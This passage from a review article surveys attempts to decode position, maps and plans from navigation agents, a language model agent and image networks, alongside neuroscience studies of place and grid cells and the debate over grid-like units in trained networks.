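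Janny and colleagues also decoded where the robot would be about six seconds later. The error was 0.767 metres with a linear decoder, and 0.441 metres with one that also received the robot's previous action and its goal. A supervisor usually knows that action and goal, and so could get some of this accuracy without reading the memory. Janny and colleagues found no evidence that the robot formed correct long-term plans.

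*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) describes an agent that saw only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it in a 10 by 10 maze. It reached the goal in 96% of new mazes. Li and Liu turned each path into a small image and looked for weighted sums of the agent's memory that correlated with weighted sums of the image's pixels. The ten best-matched pairs all had correlations above 0.8. Disturbing the parts of the memory involved doubled the length of the agent's paths and halved its success rate. The agent evidently needs those parts, but the test showed only that it navigates worse when they are disturbed. Stronger evidence of a map would be a change to the memory that moved a wall in the decoded map and made the agent walk around a wall that wasn't there.

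All of these agents except Bono's auxiliary ones can sense some of their surroundings directly. The recurrent ones compress their past into a single list of numbers, whereas transformers, the networks behind today's language models, keep a separate entry for each past step and consult the entries when they act. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer on 5-by-5 grids in which each square looked like a random list of ten numbers that changed from one grid to the next. After receiving a record of someone else's wandering path to a reward, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, often through squares that were not in the record. Random choices would produce a shortcut 2% of the time.

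Every grid had the same layout, so the network could have stored the geometry in its weights during training and used the record only to match appearances to squares. A decoder that read only the memory would then miss part of the map. Fang and Rajan also found that the entries hold both the experience and intermediate results of the network's calculations. The entry for step 12 may therefore contain something the network computed about the goal, so a supervisor should not assume that it describes only what happened at that step.

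### A language model that sees the whole grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to decode maps from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They wanted to distinguish failures where the model isn't pursuing the goal from failures where it pursues the goal with a wrong map. The model received a text drawing of a grid between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares, with walls, a goal and its own position marked, and chose one move at a time after writing out some reasoning.

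The grid was always fully visible, so this tests how the model represents a map it can see. In other trials that hid the parts the model had not yet explored, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and returned to known dead ends, even with its full history in the prompt. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made some of the same mistakes, though newer models may well do better.

The decoder received the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, together with the coordinates of one square. It classified the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor, and repeating this for every square produced a map. A small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear decoder. The neural network correctly labelled the goal's square in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, and the agent's in 72 to 100%, but it also gave these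 labels to several neighbouring squares. The most probable squares for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids. The decoded maps showed walls poorly.

Arghal and colleagues then checked the moves that were wrong on the real grid against the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of these moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

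That figure should be compared with chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a map with the goal in a random place would justify a given wrong move nearly half the time. The figures by type of grid are more persuasive. On sparsely walled grids, 88.4% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map. In mazes with a single route, where one move in four is right, the figure was 37.4%. Still, the real grid matched the model's moves better overall, with about 87% of moves optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. A supervisor who could see the grid would therefore gain little by using the decoded map to predict the next move. The decoded map might help to explain a mistake afterwards, if the error in the map comes from the model and not from the decoder.

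To test whether the model uses the decoded maps to choose its moves, the researchers made pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal had moved, so that no move was right on both, and copied the model's activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer's activity did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, for instance at the part of the prompt that contains the grid, but that amounts to showing the model a different grid. Since the maps were decoded from one layer's activity, there is no direct evidence that the model uses the information the decoder reads there to choose its moves.

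The same study tried to decode the model's plans with a decoder that predicted the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a sensible continuation from its own earlier predictions. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.49% from activity after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell instead, from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. For sequences of five moves or more, decoding worked better from the activity before the reasoning, but it got all five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so in 0.1% of cases, though a decoder could also beat that just from knowing which moves the model usually makes.

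A supervisor could not veto a route based on a forecast that is wrong more than 90% of the time. The decoder forecasts the next move more accurately, but by the end of the model's reasoning its choice of move is nearly fixed, and its output probabilities indicate that choice far more reliably than the decoder does.

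## Why decodable position does not prove a spatial code

A camera's picture depends on where the camera is, so almost anything a network computes from the picture will also depend on the camera's position. Successfully decoding position from a sighted agent is therefore hard to interpret. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested the extent of this problem by decoding position from networks never trained to navigate.

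### Place cells in networks that name objects

The researchers built a virtual laboratory and placed a camera at 289 points, in a 17 by 17 grid on a square patch of floor. At each point the camera took 24 pictures, one every 15 degrees, for a total of 6,936. They fed these pictures to networks trained to recognise objects in photographs, mainly one called VGG-16. Such a network has no memory and receives no information about movement. They then trained linear decoders to predict the camera's coordinates, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall from the network's activity.

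The decoders learned from pictures taken at about 30% of the points and were tested on pictures from the rest. Their errors were far smaller than those from guessing at random or always giving a fixed answer, such as the centre of the floor. Decoding also worked when the network was an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. Its errors were somewhat larger than the trained network's but still low, and two other network designs gave similar results.

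Luo and colleagues next applied neuroscientists' criteria for cell types to individual units. A unit counted as place-like if it had a patch of high activity covering no more than half the floor. To find units like head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular direction, they represented the unit's average activity at each heading as an arrow pointing that way and measured the length of the mean arrow. For border cells, which fire along the edges of an enclosure, they compared activity near each wall with activity in the centre. Many units met at least one of these criteria, including in the untrained networks.

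Suppose a red fire extinguisher hangs on the north wall of a room, and a unit's random weights happen to make it respond to red in the middle of the camera image. The unit is most active when the camera is near the extinguisher and facing it. Plotted on a floor plan, its activity forms a single patch by the north wall, and an experimenter would call it a place cell with a preferred heading. Random weights scramble an image but preserve what distinguishes it from others, and nearby points give similar images, so a weighted sum of thousands of such units' activities can recover the location.

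### Removing the cell-like units

To test whether the decoders depended on the cell-like units, Luo and colleagues ranked the units by how place-like they were, removed the top share and fitted a new decoder to the rest. The error hardly changed, even when they removed a large share, and removing the same number of units at random had much the same effect. They got similar results for heading and distance to the wall. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder increased the error more, but some decoding remained possible, so the information about location was spread widely across the network.

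The researchers concluded that spatial cell types may be inevitable in complex networks and superfluous to spatial cognition. The removal test supports only part of this. Because they fitted a new decoder after each removal, the test shows that location can also be decoded from the remaining units. It doesn't show whether the network used the removed units, and naming objects doesn't obviously require information about the camera's location.

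In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on networks that do need position. They focused on the many entorhinal neurons that respond to space irregularly and fit no standard type. In a talk of the same title, Nayebi (2025) said these made up about two thirds of the cells in one set of mouse recordings. Activity from other mice predicted the irregular cells' firing patterns about as well as it predicted those of grid cells, so the irregular patterns are not just noise.

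The researchers trained recurrent networks to do path integration, with velocity as the input and the activity of simulated place cells as the target output. In the two networks that best matched the mouse recordings, they deleted either the grid-like units, which made up 21 to 24% of a layer, or the border-like units, which made up 16 to 20%. Performance fell by 4% at most. When they counted only the most typical grid-like and border-like units, deleting them reduced performance about as much as deleting the same number of irregular units. With a looser definition, deleting grid-like units was slightly more harmful than deleting irregular units in one network, and slightly less harmful in the other.

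This is better evidence about function, because the network had to keep doing a spatial task without the deleted units. But its performance barely dropped when it lost a fifth of a layer, so it must have a lot of redundancy. A grid-like unit could contribute to every position estimate and still be dispensable if other units can replace it. The experiment gives no reason to think grid-like units matter more than other units, but it doesn't show that they do nothing.

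### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published Luo's paper with three public reviews and a provisional response. The editors judged the findings important and the evidence incomplete. One reviewer suspected that the virtual room was unusually easy, since its walls had strong, distinctive patterns that simple visual filters could use to tell locations apart. Another found the case against cell types convincing but asked about grid cells, which the analysis had left out.

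The reviewer's most detailed criticism concerned how closely the units resembled real cells. Most of the spatially tuned units in the networks also depended on heading, and only a small minority responded to place alone. The border-like units looked more like they detected a wall seen from a particular angle. When experimenters move a prominent landmark, an animal's head-direction cells rotate their preferred directions together, including the cells that prefer to face away from it, which a set of separate visual detectors would not do. The reviewer also found it unsurprising that a decoder could combine many weakly tuned units into a good estimate, and wanted to see a network navigate with and without the cell-like units.

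Luo and colleagues replied that they had proposed the networks as a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain. In their view, researchers should rule out this simple alternative before claiming that a cell type has a special role. They planned further tests with blurred images and altered rooms.

To establish that place cells are superfluous in rats, Luo and colleagues would have to show that recordings from rats look no better than the null hypothesis predicts, and they did not make that comparison. But the null hypothesis is a serious one for robots, because many of them process camera images with networks much like the ones they studied.

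Some of the dispute is about what the name "place cell" implies. The third reviewer took it to describe only where the cell fires, not what the firing is for. Other researchers doubt that the firing represents coordinates. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* suggests that a place cell may signal recognition, as in "I'm by the door". If someone moves the door without the animal noticing, the cell fires by the door's new position. *A memory model of rodent spatial navigation* treats place cells as memories and grid cells as non-spatial. An experimenter could decode the animal's position on any of these accounts, so successful decoding doesn't favour one over another. In a robot, activity that represents "door ahead" and activity that represents a point on a map would give the same decoded position until somebody moved the door.

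### What happens in the dark

Place cells and Luo's units differ more clearly in the dark. Every image is then the same black, so a network that processes one image at a time has the same activity everywhere, and any decoder must give the same output at every position.

Zhang, Schönfeld and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial representations of place cells in darkness are supported by path integration*, recorded 51 place cells from four rats in a round arena, first in the light, then in darkness, then in the light again. They cleaned the arena between trials to remove smells and played white noise to mask sounds. In the dark, the cells fired less and carried less information about position, and their preferred places drifted. Some cells lost their spatial firing pattern completely, while others recorded at the same time hardly changed. Touching the wall helped keep the preferred places stable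 in some cells, apparently by correcting errors accumulated during path integration.

Memory also matters. *Effects of visual inputs on neural dynamics for coding of location* reports that when mice were put into a familiar enclosure in complete darkness, their grid cells showed only a weak lattice, which became much stronger when the lights came on. When the lights went off again, the lattice weakened but stayed clearer than in the first dark session. This comparison used only nine cells from two mice. The result fits with *Experience-Dependency of Reliance on Local Visual and Idiothetic Cues for Spatial Representations*, in which rats without distant landmarks at first depended mainly on nearby visual cues, then relied more on their own movements as they gained experience.

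Place and grid cells combine what the animal senses now with its recent movements and what it remembers. An engineer can look for the same combination in a robot by covering its camera for a few seconds and checking whether the decoded position keeps up with the robot's movement.

### Checks on a decoding claim

Suppose a warehouse has ten aisles, and a decoder trained on a robot's internal activity identifies the right aisle 90% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A second decoder, trained on the camera images alone, scores 89%. With 1,000 test images, that one-point difference could easily be chance. The 90% therefore doesn't show that the network keeps track of the robot's location, because a decoder would score as well on a network that merely passed the images along.

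Information theory explains why the raw input is the right comparison. Write $I(a;b)$ for the mutual information between $a$ and $b$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a network has no memory, its activity $h$ is a function of its input $o$, and

$$I(x;h) \le I(x;o),$$

so the activity can't contain more information about the position $x$ than the picture does. For a recurrent network the limit depends on everything it has received so far:

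$$I(x_t;h_t) \le I(x_t;\,o_1,\dots,o_t).$$

Suppose a robot with memory drives into another aisle with its camera covered. A decoder given only the current image falls to 10% accuracy, while a decoder reading the network still scores 70%. The network has then kept information from earlier inputs, but it may have stored the old picture and the wheel readings without combining them into a position. The fair comparison is therefore a decoder given the recent pictures and wheel readings, not only the latest picture.

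A decoder may still do better with the network's activity than with the raw input, because the network has made the information easier to read. *Time Makes Space* (2024) gives an example from a network with memory. In a typical setting, about 80% of the network's active units scored above 5 on a measure of how much their activity reveals about position, while its sensory inputs scored 0.29. But these scores are for individual units and inputs, and a decoder given all the inputs at once might do much better than 0.29 suggests.

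Raw input can mislead researchers studying animals too. Entorhinal cells change their firing when a reward is available, but animals also move differently then. Nayebi and colleagues took a network trained only on random walks and fed it movements toward the reward. The network matched the recordings much better than it had with random movements, so much of the apparent effect of reward may reflect how the animals moved.

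Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training created what the decoder reads. Wijmans and colleagues made this comparison for their decoded maps, and the maps from the trained blind agents were clearly better. If the untrained network does just as well, the decoding gives no evidence that training produced a spatial code, though training may still have taught the network to use information that was there from the start. The result also depends on what is measured. In Nayebi's study, training always improved how well the networks predicted the activity of mouse neurons, but for most designs the untrained version came closer to the real mix of more and less grid-like cells.

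A decoder may compute the location itself instead of reading it from the network. A large neural network can learn to do this when the activity it receives contains a near-copy of the camera image. A simple decoder is less likely to, but simplicity isn't enough, since Luo's decoders were linear and still succeeded on random networks. Linear decoders can also miss spatial codes such as the grid code described earlier, which a weighted sum cannot read. When a code seems to need a more powerful decoder, researchers can give the same decoder the raw input and the untrained network's activity, and see whether it does as well on those.

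Testing in a new environment guards against a decoder that has only learned what one room looks like. Luo tested decoders at new locations, but always in the same room and usually close to training locations. Failure in a new room is harder to interpret, because a decoder trained on a rat's place cells would also fail there when the cells remap. A fairer test would use a few known positions in the new room to realign the decoder, or decode something that has the same meaning everywhere, such as the distance to the nearest wall.

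A supervisor should also want tests in which the robot is wrong about where it is. Suppose its wheels slip, and it drives as if it were in aisle 4 when it is in aisle 5. A decoder fitted to true positions may detect traces of the aisle 5 signs in the network's activity and output aisle 5. This counts as a correct answer, but it hides the mistake the supervisor needed to see. In a simulator, engineers can feed the robot false wheel readings and check whether the decoded position matches the robot's true position or the one it is acting as if it were in.

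None of this shows that the robot uses the information the decoder reads. Showing that requires an intervention. *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) describes one in mice, which ran along a two-metre virtual track and had to stop and lick in a reward zone to get sugar water. The researchers identified each mouse's place cells, then used light to activate chosen ones as the mouse passed a point before the reward zone. Activating cells that normally fired in the reward zone made the mice lick more at that point, although only about 14 of the targeted cells responded in a typical session. Activating place cells that normally fired at the start of the track did not increase licking, nor did activating a larger number of cells that were not place cells.

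This is persuasive because the mice behaved appropriately for a place they were not in, whereas disturbing a network at random usually makes behaviour worse. The mice also ran past the reward zone on more trials when the start-zone cells were activated than when the reward-zone cells were, as one would expect if they thought they were further back. This counts against the possibility that the reward-zone cells signalled an expected reward and not a location. The light probably also activated some cells outside the microscope's field of view. Even so, the experiment is good evidence against the strongest version of Luo's claim, because activating cells selected for their place fields had effects that activating other cells did not.

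### Choosing units by eye

An engineer deciding what to monitor in a robot might plot each unit's activity on the floor plan and pick the units that look like place cells. Luo's results show that a unit active only near the loading bay can appear even in a network with random weights, as a response to something visible from the bay. If the engineer ties an alarm to such a unit and a parked lorry blocks the view, the robot may drive in without triggering it. And if irregular units contribute as much to navigation as Nayebi's experiments suggest, monitoring only the units that look like place cells could miss most of what guides the robot.

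Sparse autoencoders, a more recent way of finding readable units, have related problems. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For one with about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between runs, so a "loading bay" feature from one run might be missing from the next. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up the activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Scoring features automatically for readability may not help much either, judging by the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained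 and Random Transformers* (2025).

It would be safer to choose what to monitor by its effect on behaviour. In a simulator, an engineer can alter units or groups of units as the robot approaches a junction and record which changes send it down a different aisle. Altering groups matters because changing one unit at a time may have no effect in a redundant network. The groups that steer the robot may show no clear spatial pattern when their activity is plotted on the floor plan.

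## Grid cells in trained networks and why the comparison broke down

Luo and colleagues left grid cells out of their analysis of image networks. Grid cells looked like better evidence of a code shared by brains and machines, because their triangular firing pattern seems unlikely to arise by chance. In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in networks that had learned to track position from movement alone. If brains and machines develop the same code, a decoder designed for grid cells might also work on a robot.

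### Velocity in, position out

Both groups simulated an animal wandering around a box. At each step the network received the animal's velocity and had to output its current position, which required path integration. The researchers trained it by comparing its output with the true position. They then plotted each unit's average activity at each location in the box, as they would for a rat's neuron.

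In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to compute x and y coordinates from speed and direction. They added noise to the units and penalised high activity and large input and output weights. Some units became active at several points on a regular lattice. Others were active along a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had irregular patterns. The wall units appeared earlier in training than the grid-like ones, which is roughly the order in which the corresponding cells mature in young rats.

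The lattices depended on the shape of the box. They were closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal boxes but rectangular in a square box, where real grid cells keep a triangular lattice. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats may have triangular lattices because they have experienced spaces of several shapes, and said it would be interesting to record from rats raised in a single square box.

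In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) reported triangular activity patterns in a network trained on movement in a square box. The network, built mostly at the AI company DeepMind, was trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells rather than output coordinates. A recurrent layer fed a layer of 512 units, and dropout switched off a random half of these at every training step. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained one.

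Of the 512 units, 129 counted as grid-like. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, each about 1.5 times the one before, as in some rodent recordings. The researchers retrained the network 100 times and found grid-like units every time, on average in 23% of the layer's units. None appeared without dropout or a similar constraint.

This looked like convergence because the velocity input contains no lattice, and many neuroscientists already thought grid cells performed path integration. DeepMind (2018) called its units "strikingly similar" to biological grid cells. Edvard Moser, who co-discovered grid cells, found it striking that the model had "ended up with the grid pattern we know from biology", The Scientist reported in *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

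### What a grid score measures

Researchers decide whether a unit is grid-like by calculating a grid score. They slide a copy of the unit's activity map over the original and record how well the two match at each shift. For a triangular lattice, the resulting picture has six peaks around its centre. They then rotate this picture and correlate it with the unrotated version. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150. In its common form the score is

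$$\text{grid score} = \min(r_{60},\, r_{120}) - \max(r_{30},\, r_{90},\, r_{150}),$$

where $r_{60}$ is the correlation after a 60-degree turn, and so on. If the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees are 0.7 and 0.6, and the largest of the other three is 0.1, the score is 0.5. A square lattice matches itself at 90 degrees and gets a negative score.

The score measures symmetry, which patterns other than grids can also have. A single triangular patch of activity can score well without repeating. Random noise blurred into blobs of similar size can also score well, because some of the blobs will happen to be evenly spaced. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) found that the units in Banino's network scored no higher than such noise. It also found that the network stopped tracking position when the simulated animal walked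 out through a gap in the wall. Most units kept the activity they had at the boundary, while real grid cells continue to fire in their pattern.

### Navigating with the grid-like layer

Banino and colleagues also built their network into an agent that had to find a hidden goal. A second recurrent network chose the agent's movements. Its inputs included the current activity of the 512-unit layer and a stored copy of that layer's activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. In mazes of several rooms, the agent reached the goal more often than a human expert. When the researchers opened doors that had been shut, the agent took the new shortcuts.

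They then replaced the stored goal activity with activity from another place in the arena. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, as rats do in a water maze when an experimenter removes the hidden platform. This intervention is useful to a supervisor because it shows that the agent uses the stored activity as its destination.

But the fake-goal test doesn't show that the agent needs a lattice. Only 21.4% of the units in the agent's layer were grid-like, and the researchers replaced the activity of the whole layer. In a more specific test, silencing the most grid-like units in the stored goal activity did more harm than silencing units that were not grid-like. Still, the fake goal would have worked with any code from which the second network could learn to read a location.

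### Choosing the network's target

Sorscher and colleagues wanted to explain why some networks form square lattices and others triangular ones. They trained three kinds of network to reproduce or encode simulated place cells, and varied the shape of those cells' preferred areas. When each cell had one broad bump of activity, all three kinds formed square lattices. When each cell had a centre-surround shape, with a ring of suppressed activity around the bump, the patterns became irregular. When the researchers also prevented the units' activity or connections from going negative, all three formed triangular lattices.

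They also found that a mild penalty on large recurrent weights helped a network keep tracking position outside the box it had trained in. Frey, Mathis and Mathis, in *NeuroAI* (2023), said the work identified the exact choices that lead to triangular lattices, but noted that the model learned only one grid spacing.

An earlier version of this theory dates from 2019. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested it and related work on a much larger scale in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration in a box 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, training method, target and many smaller settings. They counted a network as tracking position if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit's grid score passed a threshold. They also concentrated on settings already known to produce grids,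 which should have made grids more common.

Most of the networks learned to track position, but few formed grids. None formed grids when trained to output a pair of coordinates, an angle and a distance, or the activity of simulated place cells with simple bell-shaped responses. Grids appeared only when the simulated place cells had a particular kind of centre-surround response.

One way to make such a shape is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one. Earlier papers by Sorscher's group reported using this formula with two bumps of equal height. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code instead used a difference of softmaxes, which scales each bump's values to sum to 1 across the target cells before subtracting. When they trained networks on the published formula, no grids formed.

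They then searched for other differences of Gaussians that would work, concentrating on the range where the theory allows lattices. Of 1,086 runs, one did better than the networks trained with the softmax version. Two other runs with the same settings as that run but different random seeds did poorly.

When grids did appear, almost every network had a single module. The grid spacing grew steadily with the width of the target bumps, which the programmer chooses, so it was not a prediction about the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave the target cells some of the variety of real place cells, which often have several preferred areas of different sizes. The grids then disappeared, although the networks tracked position just as accurately.

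### Why this target favours a lattice

Some simple mathematics explains why the shape of the target matters so much. Any map of activity across a floor is a sum of waves, or stripes, of different lengths and directions. Suppose the target cells are spread evenly and all have the same shape. In a simplified version of the theory, the strength $g_k$ of a wave in a unit's map changes during training as

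$$\frac{dg_k}{dt} = \left(|\hat p(k)|^2 - \lambda\right) g_k .$$

Here $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength, $\hat p(k)$ is the amount of that wave in one target cell's map, and $\lambda$ is a constant that limits activity. The growth is exponential, so the wave with the largest $|\hat p(k)|$ soon dominates.

For a plain bell-shaped bump, $\hat p(k)$ is largest at $k=0$. This is an infinitely long wave, which means uniform activity and no pattern. For a narrow bump of width $\sigma_E$ minus a wider bump of width $\sigma_I$ with the same total volume,

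$$\hat p(k) = e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}.$$

At $k=0$ the two terms cancel, and for very short waves both are close to zero. The largest value lies in between, at

$$k_*^2 = \frac{2\ln(\sigma_I^2/\sigma_E^2)}{\sigma_I^2-\sigma_E^2}.$$

With bump widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the winning wave is about 78 centimetres long. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength. If the bumps instead have equal heights, as in the printed formula, the wider one has four times the volume of the narrower one, so the two no longer cancel at $k=0$ and uniform activity wins again.

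The formula fixes the wavelength but not the direction of the waves, so many patterns are still possible. Preventing negative activity helps select one. Three equal waves at 60 degrees to one another can add up to a triangular pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs of −1.5. Two waves at right angles give a square pattern with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2, so a unit that cannot go negative loses more of the square pattern. In the example, neighbouring peaks of the triangular lattice are about 91 centimetres apart.

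The lattice comes from the strongest wavelength in the target and the constraint that activity can't be negative. This calculation doesn't use velocity.

### The reply and the rejoinders

Sorscher's group replied in November 2022 that their theory already accounted for these results, because it predicts which targets should produce lattices. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, quote the reply as saying that the critics had accused earlier work of "non-transparent fine-tuning". They objected that they had instead criticised earlier papers for presenting grids as a natural result of path integration when the researchers had chosen a target that favours grids.

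In their reply, Sorscher's group also argued that grids were robust to changes in the width of the target bumps, showing results for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their own test from 8 to 20 centimetres, this time with 4,096 units as in the reply, and again found that grids could disappear. Sorscher's group also released code in which plain bell-shaped targets produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a different architecture, and that the lattices depended on heavy dropout, a high learning rate and a particular training algorithm, none of which was needed for accurate path integration.

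Some of their other results did not match the theory. Networks only occasionally formed lattices within the range where the theory predicts them. When they prevented negative activity, both square and triangular lattices became more common, sometimes in the same network, although the theory predicts that triangular ones should dominate. The theory describes an idealised unit that has already settled into a fixed map of the floor, so it may well leave out much of what happens while a recurrent network is learning.

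A companion paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), used recordings from 320 sessions to check whether real place cells cover space as evenly as the theory assumes. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that both the even coverage and the centre-surround shape are biologically unlikely.

Both sides accept that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the main result, that networks with the right target and no negative activity can form triangular lattices, and they don't object to researchers building grids in deliberately if they say so. Sorscher and colleagues identify centre-surround outputs and non-negative activity as essential, and the group had already noted in its 2019 paper that several modules do not emerge. The two sides disagree about whether these extra ingredients are reasonable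 assumptions about the brain or build the expected result into the model.

Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the sensitivity to settings fatal, since the brain could simply use the settings that work. They are more troubled by the centre-surround target, because plain bell-shaped curves fit real place cells better. They also point out that networks that only encode position with this kind of target form lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, which experimenters do not see in animals. Requiring the network to path-integrate as well makes the lattices line up with one another, as they do in a real module.

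### Matching brain recordings

Many of these networks predict brain recordings very well, which seems hard to reconcile with the criticism. In Nayebi's study, described earlier, the best networks predicted mouse neurons nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect how varied the networks' activity is. To predict a neuron, researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's units, and a network with more varied activity gives them more to work with. They measured the variety as

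$$\frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2},$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the variance of the activity along its $r$-th independent direction. Ten directions with equal variance give 10, and a single dominant direction gives about 1. The networks with higher values tended to predict the mouse neurons better. Other groups found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

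This correlation comes from a handful of network designs, and Schaeffer and colleagues initially called it preliminary. Even so, it is a reason not to base the choice of a robot's decoder on how well the robot's network "matches" the entorhinal cortex. A good match could simply mean that the network has many different patterns that can be combined to reproduce the neurons' activity.

### Tracking position without the grid units

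A more serious mismatch is in what the grid units do. According to the leading theory of the brain's grid cells, they help track position as part of a continuous attractor network. The connections in such a network hold its activity in one of a continuous range of stable patterns and let movement shift it smoothly from one pattern to the next.

The simplest example tracks heading. Its neurons can be drawn as a ring, each standing for one direction, with a bump of activity at the current heading. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits more distant neurons, which holds the bump together and keeps it in place when the animal is still. Two more sets of neurons receive the bump's position and the animal's turning speed. One set sends its output one step clockwise round the ring, and the other sends its output one step anticlockwise. When the animal turns, one set becomes more active and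 moves the bump in that set's direction. Researchers have since confirmed a circuit of this kind in the fruit fly.

For position on a floor, the ring becomes the torus described earlier. The theory then requires cells that have the same lattice as ordinary grid cells but fire mainly when the animal moves in a particular direction. Such cells exist in a neighbouring layer of the entorhinal cortex. The theory also predicts that each of them sends its output to grid cells whose lattices are shifted slightly in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington cite recent work that estimated these connections from spike timing and found the shift. Together with the persistence of the torus in sleep, this is strong evidence for the theory, though inferring connections from spike timing is less direct than tracing them.

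Trained networks at first seemed to work in the same way. Frey and colleagues recount that Sorscher's group arranged the units of a trained network on a virtual sheet and found a hexagonal pattern of activity and attractor-like dynamics. But that resemblance doesn't establish which units track position. Dorrell and Whittington report that studies led by Schøyen and Pettersen found band-like units in standard networks, which are active in parallel stripes across the floor. These units appear to do the path integration, and the network can track position without its grid units.

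Later work by Chu and colleagues, which the review also describes, explains how. The network splits the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. Each group of band-like units acts as a ring that tracks movement along one direction. If $\mathbf{k}_1$ and $\mathbf{k}_2$ describe the spacing and direction of the two sets of stripes, a movement $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ changes the phases on the two rings by

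$$\Delta\phi_1 = \mathbf{k}_1\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x}, \qquad \Delta\phi_2 = \mathbf{k}_2\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x}.$$

The two phases are enough to produce a grid pattern. For stripes at the right angle to each other, a unit can add three waves,

$$\cos\phi_1 + \cos\phi_2 + \cos(\phi_1+\phi_2),$$

and cut off the negative part, which gives a triangular lattice. In this sketch the grid unit receives the phases but plays no part in updating them. Removing it would change the output somewhat, but the rings would go on tracking movement.

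In the attractor theory, by contrast, grid cells hold the position estimate, so removing them would stop the tracking. An experimenter comparing activity maps would see triangular lattices in both systems and could easily miss this difference.

### The dispute in 2026

Dorrell and Whittington argue that the field now largely agrees on why grid cells are useful. In their account, grid cells provide an accurate code for position that allows path integration under biological limits, chiefly that firing rates must be low and cannot be negative. A grid module is useful because it is easy to update as the animal moves. Accuracy alone does not favour grids, because all the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same places.

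They also explain why most trained networks form only one module. Many training objectives keep rewarding a network for separating two places that its activity already separates well. Dorrell and Whittington prefer an objective that penalises a pair of different places by

$$e^{-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $g(x)$ is the network's activity at place $x$. Once two activities are much further apart than $\sigma$, the penalty is nearly zero and there is little to gain from separating them further. The network does better to work on places that it still confuses, and several modules can help with that.

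They know of only two models that produce several properly aligned modules without having them built in, one of their own and one by Schaeffer's group. Both use this kind of objective, and neither trains on simulated place cells. But both let the animal's movement change the network's connections directly, so they do not reproduce the direction-sensitive grid cells of the attractor theory. No model yet reproduces all the main features of real grid cells.

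eLife published the review in July 2026 with reports from three referees, who thought it overstated the experimental evidence that grid cells serve path integration. Dorrell and Whittington agreed and promised to soften the claim. Experiments that disrupt grid cells also affect other things, and it is hard to make a rodent rely on path integration alone. Dorrell and Whittington still think the combined evidence supports a role in path integration. One referee also noted that real lattices vary slightly in spacing and orientation within a module, and that Sorscher's model loosely reproduces this variation.

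In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) avoid the disputed target. They trained a network of 2,048 units to predict its next sensory input from its turning, its speed, and an incomplete, noisy version of its current input. The network never received coordinates or simulated place cells. Only half the units received the inputs directly, and the rest received them through connections within the network. Each unit could excite or inhibit others but not both, as is true of most real neurons.

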